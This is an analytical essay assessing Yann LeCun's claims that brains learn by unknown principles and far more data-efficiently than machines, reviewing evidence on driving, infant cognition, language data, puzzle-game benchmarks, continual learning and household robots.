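LeCun's claim that the principles of learning in brains are unknown is false for individual synapses. Wright and Komiyama (2025) justifiably say in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought* that they have identified some of the rules the brain uses. LeCun's claim is only partly true of the objective, because reward prediction is a real principle even if its exact form is in doubt. It is still true of credit assignment, though less so than in 2015, and it is most true of organisation, which LeCun now emphasises.

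Many neuroscientists would probably agree with LeCun that the principles of learning in brains are unknown. Francioni and colleagues write that how the brain solves credit assignment "remains unknown", and *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* opens with a similar statement. Mark Harnett, who led the work with Francioni, told MIT's news service that 50 years of studies have revealed many ways to change the strength of connections, but that the field does not understand how those changes are "orchestrated to actually produce efficient learning".

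## Do people and animals learn from less data than machines?

Scientists trying to work out how the brain learns mostly assume that it learns efficiently. LeCun does too, and the evidence he cites most often is that people and animals need far less experience than machines to reach a given skill. His examples are teenagers learning to drive, babies learning that things fall, and the amount of data that reaches a child's eyes. These examples measure different things, and in the last one the child receives more data than the machine.

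### Twenty hours at the wheel

LeCun says in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) that a teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours. The best self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trials in simulation, and still drove less reliably than people. In his lecture slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), LeCun was still asking where his "Level 5" car was, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can.

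Driverless cars have improved since then. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts their total at about 200 million miles on public roads. Researchers at Waymo compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Waymo limits its service to areas it has chosen, so its cars aren't Level 5, but within those areas they no longer drive less reliably than people.

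Waymo's cars needed far more than 20 hours of driving to reach that point. At 30 miles an hour, a teenager covers 600 miles in 20 hours, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 300,000 times as far. That ratio overstates the difference in training, because many of those miles were taxi rides rather than lessons, and nobody outside the company knows how few miles would have been enough. The teenager is also a worse driver. Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. But adjusting for these factors is unlikely to remove most of a 300,000-fold difference.

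Childhood experience might explain why teenagers can learn to drive from so few lessons. A 17-year-old has spent more than 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. *Dissolving* likens driving lessons to fine-tuning, the short final training that adapts a network to one job after long general training. On this view, it is unfair to compare the lessons alone with all the data a machine has processed.

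LeCun accepts that teenagers can learn to drive in 20 hours because of what they learned in childhood, and says machines lack this background knowledge. In 2022 he said that people and animals learn enormous amounts of it by watching, with very little interaction. This is why a teenager who has never driven on snow expects the car to skid. LeCun wants to know how childhood produces that knowledge.

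Steven Byrnes made a similar point in the comments on the essay. He wrote that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that size is part of the reason. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, while a brain has some 150 trillion synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years without a break is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times a teenager's practice but less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life.

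Machines are far behind people if one counts only driving practice, but they might not be behind at all if one counts everything. No one has built the machine that would settle the question, and the essay's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes is right that the machine's absence is evidence that people can do something machines can't. It is weaker evidence that machines lack a principle, since some of the difficulty may be cost.

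### What babies know, and when

LeCun's slides include a chart, credited to Dupoux, of what babies come to understand between birth and 14 months. It covers object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists), solidity, support, gravity and inertia. According to Meta AI's summary of his views, babies grasp gravity at around nine months, after less than 3,000 hours awake.

The evidence comes mostly from timing how long babies look at impossible events. In a 1987 study, Renée Baillargeon showed babies a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box behind it. The screen then either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung all the way down, as if the box had vanished. Babies of four and a half months looked longer when it swung all the way down, and so did some a month younger. Jean Piaget had dated object permanence to about eight months, because younger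 babies don't reach for a toy under a cloth. Some critics replied that Baillargeon's babies may simply have preferred to watch a screen that moves further.

In 1992 Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues dropped a ball behind a screen while four-month-olds watched. When the researchers raised the screen, the babies looked longer if the ball lay under a shelf it would have had to pass through, but not if it had stopped in mid-air. Babies therefore seem to expect objects to be solid some months before they expect them to fall.

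Gravity and support look like things babies learn. Baillargeon found that at three months babies expect a box to stay up if it touches another box at all, and that they don't consider how much of it is resting on the other box until about six and a half months. Expectations that appear earlier are harder to interpret. Dupoux and colleagues cite Spelke's experiments as examples of learning by observation, but Spelke thinks they reveal "core knowledge" that babies are born with. Experiments on animals give her view some support. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested chicks a few days old that had never seen one object hide another. When the object the chicks followed like a mother disappeared, they went to whichever of two screens was large enough to hide it.

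A four-month-old has been awake for little more than 1,000 hours. Learning object permanence in that time would be impressive, but babies may be born with it, so LeCun's chart is better evidence of fast learning for gravity than for object permanence. Even for gravity, the gap between babies and machines may not be enormous, since the video model trained on a single week of footage could spot some impossible events.

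### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues that text is too small a source of data. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a January lecture at the University of Washington, estimated what reaches a child's brain through the eyes in four years:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

An LLM of the time was trained on about 10^13 pieces of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had seen about 50 times as much data. In the Harvard version of the lecture that March, also called *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun adds that within 300 hours a child has seen more data than the LLM.

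By September 2025 LeCun had changed the figures on both sides of the comparison. He had lowered his estimate for each fibre to 1 byte per second, and LLMs were training on three times as much text, which he counted at three bytes per token.

| | Early 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes |
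| LLM's text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes |
| Child's data divided by LLM's | 58 | 1.3 |
| Waking hours the child needs to catch up | about 280 | 12,500 |

In both versions, LeCun concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than an LLM. A large error in the estimates would overturn that conclusion in the second version but not in the first. He was still making the argument in 2026, when The Next Web reported that he put the data for both the child and the LLM at roughly 10^14 bytes.

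The lower rate is probably the better one. *Dissolving* cites a 2006 study of guinea-pig eyes which suggests that a human fibre carries about 10 bits per second, or a little over one byte. The essay also counts two eyes as 1.2, since they see nearly the same scene, and uses a text collection of 4 × 10^13 pieces at two bytes each. On those assumptions, a four-year-old and the LLM have taken in about the same amount of data, roughly 0.9 × 10^14 and 0.8 × 10^14 bytes respectively.

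Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, because so much of what a child sees repeats. The eye removes some of this repetition, as roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells feed each optic nerve of a million fibres, but the kitchen still looks much the same from second to second and day to day. LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a network can predict a hidden part of a scene only if the rest contains clues to it. That is true, but a child still learns less from the thousandth view of the kitchen than from the first. Text is repetitive too, though less so. *Dissolving* estimates that it could be compressed to about a quarter of its stored size.

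Blind children are a greater problem for the argument. Byrnes guesses, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. If so, a child born blind receives about 10^12 bytes in four years, nearly 80 times less than the text used to train an LLM. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent and capable as everyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. Common sense therefore can't depend on a huge volume of visual data. This weakens LeCun's argument about volume but supports his more basic claim, since a blind child must learn a great deal from relatively little data.

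Machines no longer lack video to learn from either. V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on over a million hours of it, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

### Can the child have both more data and less?

The driving example counts only practice at driving, and by that measure the learner needs very little data. The comparison here counts all of the child's experience, which amounts to more data than the machine has. Both can be true, and LeCun believes that people need little practice at driving because they already have a great deal of general experience.

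However, LeCun can't use both examples as evidence that people learn from little data. If a child takes in 10^14 bytes, that is a very large dataset, and a supporter of known methods can reply that machines just need more video. LeCun would answer that present methods can't turn video into the kind of knowledge a teenager already has when learning to drive. He may be right, but this repeats his claim about the missing objective, and the byte count adds little support for it.

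### What the genome can carry

Some of a child's preparation comes from evolution. Anthony Zador, who led the NeuroAI paper that LeCun signed, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from wiring the genome provides, and much less from clever learning. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches. But the genome is too small to list a large brain's wiring, as Marblestone also points out, and Zador worked out by how much. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need

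37 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The human genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, about 600,000 times too few to list the brain's connections, even if it encoded nothing else. The genome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, holds 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 58,000 needed to list the 7,000 or so connections among its 302 neurons.

So a baby can't inherit anything like the trained weights of an LLM. It must instead inherit rules that produce wiring. Listing the connections from each of a million cells to its four nearest neighbours would take 80 million bits, but the rule that each cell connects to its four nearest neighbours fits in a sentence. Dupoux and colleagues note, for example, that newborns' preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a white background, which is enough to keep a baby looking at the people it needs to learn from.

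Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be an advantage, because it forces evolution to keep general rules and drop details. In 2024, he and his colleagues tested the idea by compressing the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, networks rebuilt from the compressed weights performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the rebuilt networks also adapted better to new tasks.

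Evolution counts as a lot of prior training if measured by the time it took, but not by the amount of information it produced. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used to train an LLM, but it took hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution to produce. This prior training makes it unfair to compare a newborn with a randomly initialised network. The genome's small size is also mildly encouraging for LeCun, because it means engineers might find an equivalent without repeating evolution's search. Evolution can't explain everything people learn quickly, though, as Sutskever's example of mathematics suggests.

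### Language from 100 million words

Children hear a few million words a year, so the usual estimate of 100 million by age 13 is generous. In his 2025 slides, LeCun puts an LLM's training text at 2 × 10^13 words, 200,000 times that estimate.

Since 2023 a yearly contest called BabyLM has tested how much of that text a machine needs. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, from sources such as transcribed conversation, speech to children and children's books. One test uses pairs of sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps" and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, was correct about 85% of the time, close to the 89% that individual people score. Across all the contest's tests, it outscored models trained on trillions of words.

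So grammar doesn't require trillions of words. But the early winners went over their text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 rules limit training to ten passes. More importantly, the tests cover a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with language. No model trained on only 100 million words can explain a joke, follow a long argument and hold a conversation as well as a teenager.

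Many entrants in the 2023 contest tried to imitate childhood by starting with easier text, and mostly gained little. In 2024, no entry that added pictures beat the organisers' baseline, and entries that used more computation tended to do better. These results don't fit LeCun's account very well, though a curriculum designed by a person is a poor substitute for a child's own choice of what to attend to.

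*Dissolving* suggests that the brain's size explains part of the gap, since larger networks need less data. The scaling formula from DeepMind makes it possible to check how far this goes. Its 70-billion-weight model reached a loss of 1.94 after 1.4 trillion pieces of text. For an infinitely large network the term for size disappears, so the same loss requires

411 / D^0.28 = 1.94 − 1.69 = 0.25

which gives a D of about 300 billion. Even unlimited size reduces the text needed less than fivefold, and leaves more than 2,000 times what a child hears. The formula may not hold so far outside the range DeepMind tested, and the target isn't quite fair to machines, because LLMs already predict the next word better than people do. Still, size alone doesn't look like enough.

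Companies have also had little reason to economise on data while new text was cheap. *Dissolving* cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. It also describes an experiment in which a model wrote new documents based on pairs of related old ones. Training on the new documents gave up to 60% of the improvement expected from 20 times as much real text. These methods need less data but more computation, and they reduce the data needed by much less than a factor of 2,000.

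### One child's camera, and some chicks

A fairer comparison gives a machine the same experience as a child. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University tried this in 2024 with video from a head camera that one baby wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period and included 37,500 transcribed utterances.

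Their network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists similar when frame and utterance occurred together and different when they did not, by raising

e^(similarity to the right frame) / sum of e^(similarity to each frame in the batch)

They then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's own surroundings. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67% on the same test. On clean photographs of objects the child had not seen, the new network scored only 35%.

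So a general method with no built-in knowledge of language can start to connect words with things from a hundredth of a child's experience. But people had already turned the speech into separate written words, the test covered only 22 common concepts, and most two-year-olds also make sentences. The 35% result shows an especially important limitation, since a child who knows "ball" recognises balls in other people's houses.

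Researchers can control an animal's experience much more strictly. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) raised newborn chicks in chambers where they saw only one object. They rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick moving around would have seen, and trained transformers on those images without labels. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did, so for this one skill the machines needed no more data than the animals.

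### Learning a new game

Games make it easy to count attempts. The extreme case is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Dissolving* estimates that it learned from 18 years of recorded human play and then 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in under a year.

Newer programs do far better by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2 gets two hours of play on each of 26 old Atari games, about as long as the human tester practised. Researchers score each game by

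(program's points − points from random play) / (person's points − points from random play)

so that 1 means human level. The program's median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, and it beat the person in 15 games. The mean hides huge differences. In *Asterix* it scored about 62,000 points to the person's 8,500, or 7.5 on this scale, and in *Private Eye* about 100 to nearly 70,000, or 0.001. Byrnes objects that two hours is a misleading figure when the program also rehearses so much in its own model. A person who stops to rehearse a game mentally is no longer paying attention to it.

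People do well at games like *Private Eye* partly because they know what such games are about. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed this advantage by redrawing a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and monsters were unrecognisable. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most such changes had little effect on a learning program that they tested on a related game, because it had started with no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

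The best test would therefore use unfamiliar games and a machine with plenty of general knowledge. Dupoux and colleagues proposed something like it in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 the same month. It contains 135 puzzle games, played in turns on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. Only 25 of the games are public, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays them. For each level a machine completes, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score as

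(actions a first-time human player needed / actions the machine needed)²

A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an alternative. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

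With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it decides to keep. The alternative also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. This seems the fairer comparison with human players, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the change tripled an earlier model's score. That score was low, so the software can't explain the whole rise to Astra's result, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for it. Constantin adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

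*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the alternative software, and that the winner of a separate competition scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), by an entrant in that competition, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a freely available LLM, a single graphics card and no internet connection. The system learns a game without changing any of its weights. It tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out.

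These results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't learn new tasks quickly. People and the machine both start with a great deal of experience, as the teenager does in LeCun's driving example, and the machine then learns from fewer actions. ARC Prize says Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Those rules are a world model, though not the kind LeCun wants to build. The comparison is limited because the score counts only actions, not thinking, and Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The games also wait for the player to act, and they don't involve blurred images or slippery or heavy objects.

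### Which gaps remain

LeCun's first premise, that people learn in ways machines do not, is too broad. Machines no longer need more attempts than people to learn a new puzzle game, and the chick experiment suggests that the premise was never true for some basic kinds of vision. His byte counts don't support it, and the usual comparison with learning to drive exaggerates the difference by leaving out the driver's childhood experience.

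The claim that people learn from less data holds up best for physical skills and language. People can use their general experience of the world to learn a new physical skill with a few hours of practice. Waymo's success doesn't show that machines can do this, because its cars learned to drive by driving. Children learn to use language from perhaps 100 million words, whether or not they can see. Machines now use language extremely well, but nobody has trained one to do so on so few words. Of all these comparisons, the one for language is the hardest to explain by childhood, evolution or the size of the brain.

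## Does human-level AI need to learn as animals do?

LeCun's third premise is that AI can't reach human level without the principles by which people learn. This might be false even if nobody has found those principles. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as human level, and partly on what machines can achieve by other means, such as keeping notes or pooling the experience of thousands of robots.

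### Human-level at what?

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning professor at New York University, said that AI already beats most people on problems they can solve on paper. LeCun, his colleague there, answered by pointing to self-driving cars, household robots and cats. He had made much the same point on a podcast seven months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

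Wilson and LeCun can both be right, because LeCun's examples are outside the class of problems Wilson was discussing. The mathematical results of the following autumn strengthened Wilson's claim but had no bearing on LeCun's example of cats. That example isn't enough to establish LeCun's conclusion, though. Cats can't solve problems on paper, so whatever makes them agile is clearly not enough for intellectual work, and nobody has shown that it is necessary.

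LeCun distinguishes human-level AI from "advanced machine intelligence", the phrase behind his company's name. He told Manyika that the latter means the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, and need not be human-level. Human-level AI must have all the capabilities of humans, so a machine that outperformed most professors at some tasks but lacked abilities humans share with cats would not qualify.

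Other people set different standards. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, sort these standards by which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. They discuss definitions from Hassabis, OpenAI, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, and propose their own.

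| Whose standard | What the system must do | Physical skills? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Have all the abilities of people | Yes |
| Hassabis | Do "pretty much any cognitive task" people can | Apparently not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult | No |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | In part, since much paid work is physical |
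| Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently | Depends on the tasks |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn to exceed people at any human task, and at useful tasks people can't do | Yes |

AI may not yet meet even a narrower standard. Hassabis leaves out physical skills, yet he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI was "nowhere near" human level, as Fortune (2026) reported. Excluding physical skills does change what LeCun has to show. He could no longer argue that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis falls short of human level because it can't load a dishwasher. He would have to show that something is missing from the intellectual work itself.

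LeCun's own paper with Goldfeder and colleagues weakens the dishwasher objection. It argues that a system with limited capacity does better if it specialises, and that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. That is sensible, but it then seems unfair to fault an AI mathematician for being unable to fold laundry. Several specialists could meet the standard together. LeCun could reply that he cares about how quickly each specialist learns, since the paper proposes to measure intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills. By that measure, the best models already do well at unfamiliar puzzle games but badly at driving.

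He could also argue that intellectual work depends on understanding the physical world. Pure mathematics evidently doesn't, but much of engineering or medicine may, because a plan that looks fine in writing can fail when a part won't fit or a patient can't swallow the pill.

Office work would be a good test. If systems built with known methods took over most of it, including jobs whose results no computer can check, while robots still lagged behind cats, LeCun would be right about that lag but wrong about the rest. If such systems went on proving theorems for years but still couldn't run an ordinary project without somebody correcting them, that would count against his critics.

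### The quarrel over "general"

On the same podcast in December 2025, LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

LeCun relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a learner has opened two of three boxes, each holding a black or a white ball. Of the eight ways to fill the boxes, two match what the learner has seen, one with a black third ball and one with a white. So if every arrangement is equally likely, no method of guessing the third ball is better than any other. A learner can do better only if some arrangements are more common than others and its guesses suit those arrangements, which means it is specialised.

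Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He meant that the brain's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough. A simple calculation supports them. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30. A rule that labels each pattern yes or no with no regularity takes about 10^30 bits to write down, and a brain has about 10^15 synapses. People could learn at most a vanishingly small share of such rules.

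But no computer could either, and nobody would want one to. The rules people care about, such as whether the squares form a letter A, are highly structured, so the theorem gives little evidence about whether one system could learn everything that matters to people.

LeCun said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good reply to Goldfeder and colleagues, who say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, because it is difficult to define that range so that it includes designing airliners but still excludes much.

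LeCun and Hassabis disagree about little once "general" has a fixed meaning. Both accept that people are better at some things than others, that finite systems specialise, and that machines will eventually match people in every domain. They still disagree about when and how this will happen, and defining "general" won't settle either question.

### Learning on the job

Doing most jobs involves getting better at them, so the complaint that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" matters under almost any standard for human-level AI. Some of LeCun's rivals share this complaint. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience.

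The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old knowledge. It can happen even in a model with two weights:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

If both weights start at 0 and the model is trained to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises each weight to 1. If the model is then trained to answer 0 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, only w1 affects the answer, so training lowers w1 to 0 and leaves w2 at 1. The model now gets the second case right, but its answer to the first has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would give the right answer in both cases. The model forgot the first answer because nothing in the second round of training preserved it.

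Developers have several ways to get by without changing the weights. One is to give the model a long context, which is the text it can take into account at once. Some models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Someone who took in 20,000 words each workday would fill that in under eight weeks. The model loses whatever it picked up when the session ends. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

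A model can also keep written notes and read them at the start of the next session. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* describes two products that do this partly in the background. Anthropic's agents review their history after a session, and OpenAI's version reportedly raised ChatGPT's success at recalling things about users from 41.5% to 82.8%. This "dreaming" seems to improve the model's notes without changing its weights. Retrieval is similar, except that the system searches a large store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the context.

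Notes can hold lessons as well as facts, such as "this client dislikes long emails". They work less well for anything people learn by practice and can't easily put into words, like hearing that an engine is about to fail. A note is also useful only if the model looks it up when it is needed.

Periodic retraining does change the weights, and it can add skills as well as facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes a simple way to keep the accounts:

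change in accuracy = share of questions newly right − share newly wrong

If 12% of the questions on a test go from wrong to right in a new version of a model, and 5% go from right to wrong, its accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. But retraining from scratch on a larger dataset is too expensive to do often, so a model that makes a mistake at work one day won't have learned from it by the next.

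### How well can a model learn without forgetting?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest case in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a small open model on 20 of them, one after another. They then asked it questions about the first 19 that required some thought, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

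The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training that repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% after training that used 24 varied examples per fact. When the relevant fact was placed in the prompt instead, the original model gave an answer that included the fact 91% of the time. This marking was more lenient, so the gap between training and prompting is somewhat smaller than it looks.

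How well the model retained an earlier fact depended mostly on how it was trained on later facts. Switching the later training from repetition to varied examples raised the score on the earlier fact by about 38 points, while varying the training on the earlier fact itself made little difference. The main problem with repetition seems to be that it damages old knowledge, more than that it fails to add new knowledge. Some of the damage may be superficial, because a model that failed every question about a fact usually still assigned a higher probability to the sentence stating it than it did before training.

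Several groups have reduced forgetting by changing how training works:

- *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) changes only the weights that a new fact activates unusually strongly. Performance on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the new facts and 71% with a popular method that adds a small set of extra weights.
- Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one copy of a model to teach another. The teacher sees a worked example in its prompt and the student doesn't, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.
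- Behrouz and colleagues give a model periods of "sleep", in which it copies recent knowledge into newly activated weights and then writes itself practice material. After training on a passage, it answered 48.9% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.4% after ordinary training and 31.9% with none.

None of these results is close to what a person does in a new job. The model that sleeps still gets more than half the questions wrong. More encouragingly, its score fell only slightly, to 46.2%, when it had to learn 200 passages at once. Self-distillation may also suit skills better than facts. O'Neill and colleagues tried a similar method on their invented facts and got 27% to 31%, well below the 46% from ordinary training on varied examples. A model in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) learned four batches of 500 facts in turn and kept only 31% of its recall of the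 first batch.

These are mostly small models, and larger ones may behave differently. All the methods use backpropagation, so if one of them works at scale, supporters of known methods can cite it as support for their view. LeCun could answer that deciding when to sleep and what to rehearse is the organisation of learning he says is missing. That would be a reasonable answer, though engineers set the schedule in these experiments.

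### Do any models already learn in use?

In June 2026 Behrouz and colleagues still described LLMs as "largely static" after release. It isn't clear that any flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has changed in this respect since, and these companies publish little about how they run their systems.

A narrower product, the code autocomplete tool from the company Cursor, has come close. In September 2025 Cursor said that it retrained the tool's model on which suggestions users accepted and rejected, and released new versions several times a day. Releasing a version and collecting enough responses for the next training step took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning was thus updating the model's weights from experience. But all users share the same model, so it learns what programmers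 generally like, not how a particular office works. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a research system that also updates its weights from feedback in deployment, and rehearses past experiences to limit forgetting.

Companies also keep weights fixed for reasons other than forgetting. They test a model before release, and the results are less informative if the model changes afterwards. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. So the lack of products that keep learning after release is only weak evidence that nobody knows how to build them.

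The best test would be to give an AI system and a capable person the same unfamiliar job for a year and compare how much each improves, regardless of how they learn. If the AI, with fixed weights and good notes, improved as much as the person, LeCun would be wrong that human-level AI needs this kind of learning. If it levelled off after a week while the person kept improving, his critics would have to concede that notes and long contexts are no substitute.

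### Robots in other people's homes

LeCun has a formula for why he expects LLMs to fail at long tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance of a mistake at each step and n is the number of steps. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, a model completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 tries. The formula assumes that no mistake is ever corrected. Models that check their work can go back and fix mistakes, as they must have done many times in producing the autumn's proofs.

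A robot can sometimes go back and redo a step too. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the chore 36% of the time. If it can notice a failure and try that step once more, it finishes about 95% of the time. Retrying works if the robot failed to pick up a sock, but not if it dropped a glass and broke it. LeCun's formula is therefore more convincing for household chores than for mathematics.

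In April 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published one of the more careful tests of robots in unfamiliar homes. Its model, π0.5, began as a network trained on images and text from the internet. The company then trained it to produce robot movements, using recordings of people steering robots by remote control. About 400 hours of these recordings showed mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Those hours made up only 2.4% of the examples in the main stage of training, and the rest came from other robots and the internet.

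In homes it had never seen, the robot put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and tidied a bed, sometimes working for 10 to 15 minutes. It made plenty of mistakes, but it got better as the number of homes in its training data grew, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test home. This probably casts doubt on LeCun's dinner-table example, if clearing the table slowly and with some failures counts, though it was well short of what a ten-year-old can do.

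In November 2025 the company reported that a later model had improved by practising, using a form of reinforcement learning to learn from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks it got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. It folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without stopping. The same month another company, Generalist, said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and that performance rose predictably with more data, as it had for models trained on text.

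These results are about a year old or more, and robots have probably improved since. The products on sale were less capable than the robots in the demonstrations. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have remote workers guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

Generalist's 270,000 hours are about three times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, which is very slow learning by LeCun's standard. But as Hinton pointed out, identical networks can share what they learn, so a machine may not need an animal's data efficiency. Spread over a million robots, 270,000 hours is 16 minutes each, which may be a fairer measure of what each robot needs. Sharing is probably the strongest objection to LeCun's premise, but it only helps with skills that many robots need, not with learning where one family keeps its pans or how to open its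 broken drawer.

World models have also helped. In May 2025 researchers led by Nvidia used a video generator to make videos of a robot doing new tasks, worked out the robot's movements from the videos, and trained the robot on them. It learned 22 new behaviours, some in unfamiliar places, although people had recorded it doing only one pick-and-place task in one room. V-JEPA 2's trials with cups and boxes needed even less robot data, but they took place on laboratory tables.

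So the progress in homes came mainly from known methods: pretraining on the internet, imitation and then reinforcement learning. World models played a supporting part, and the one used to produce new tasks for Nvidia's robot did so by generating video, which LeCun considers the wrong approach. More people are now working on the alternatives. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who left his studies of LLMs at Brown University to found a world-model company because he felt the fundamental research on LLMs was over. His move shows where some researchers expect progress, but it isn't a research result.

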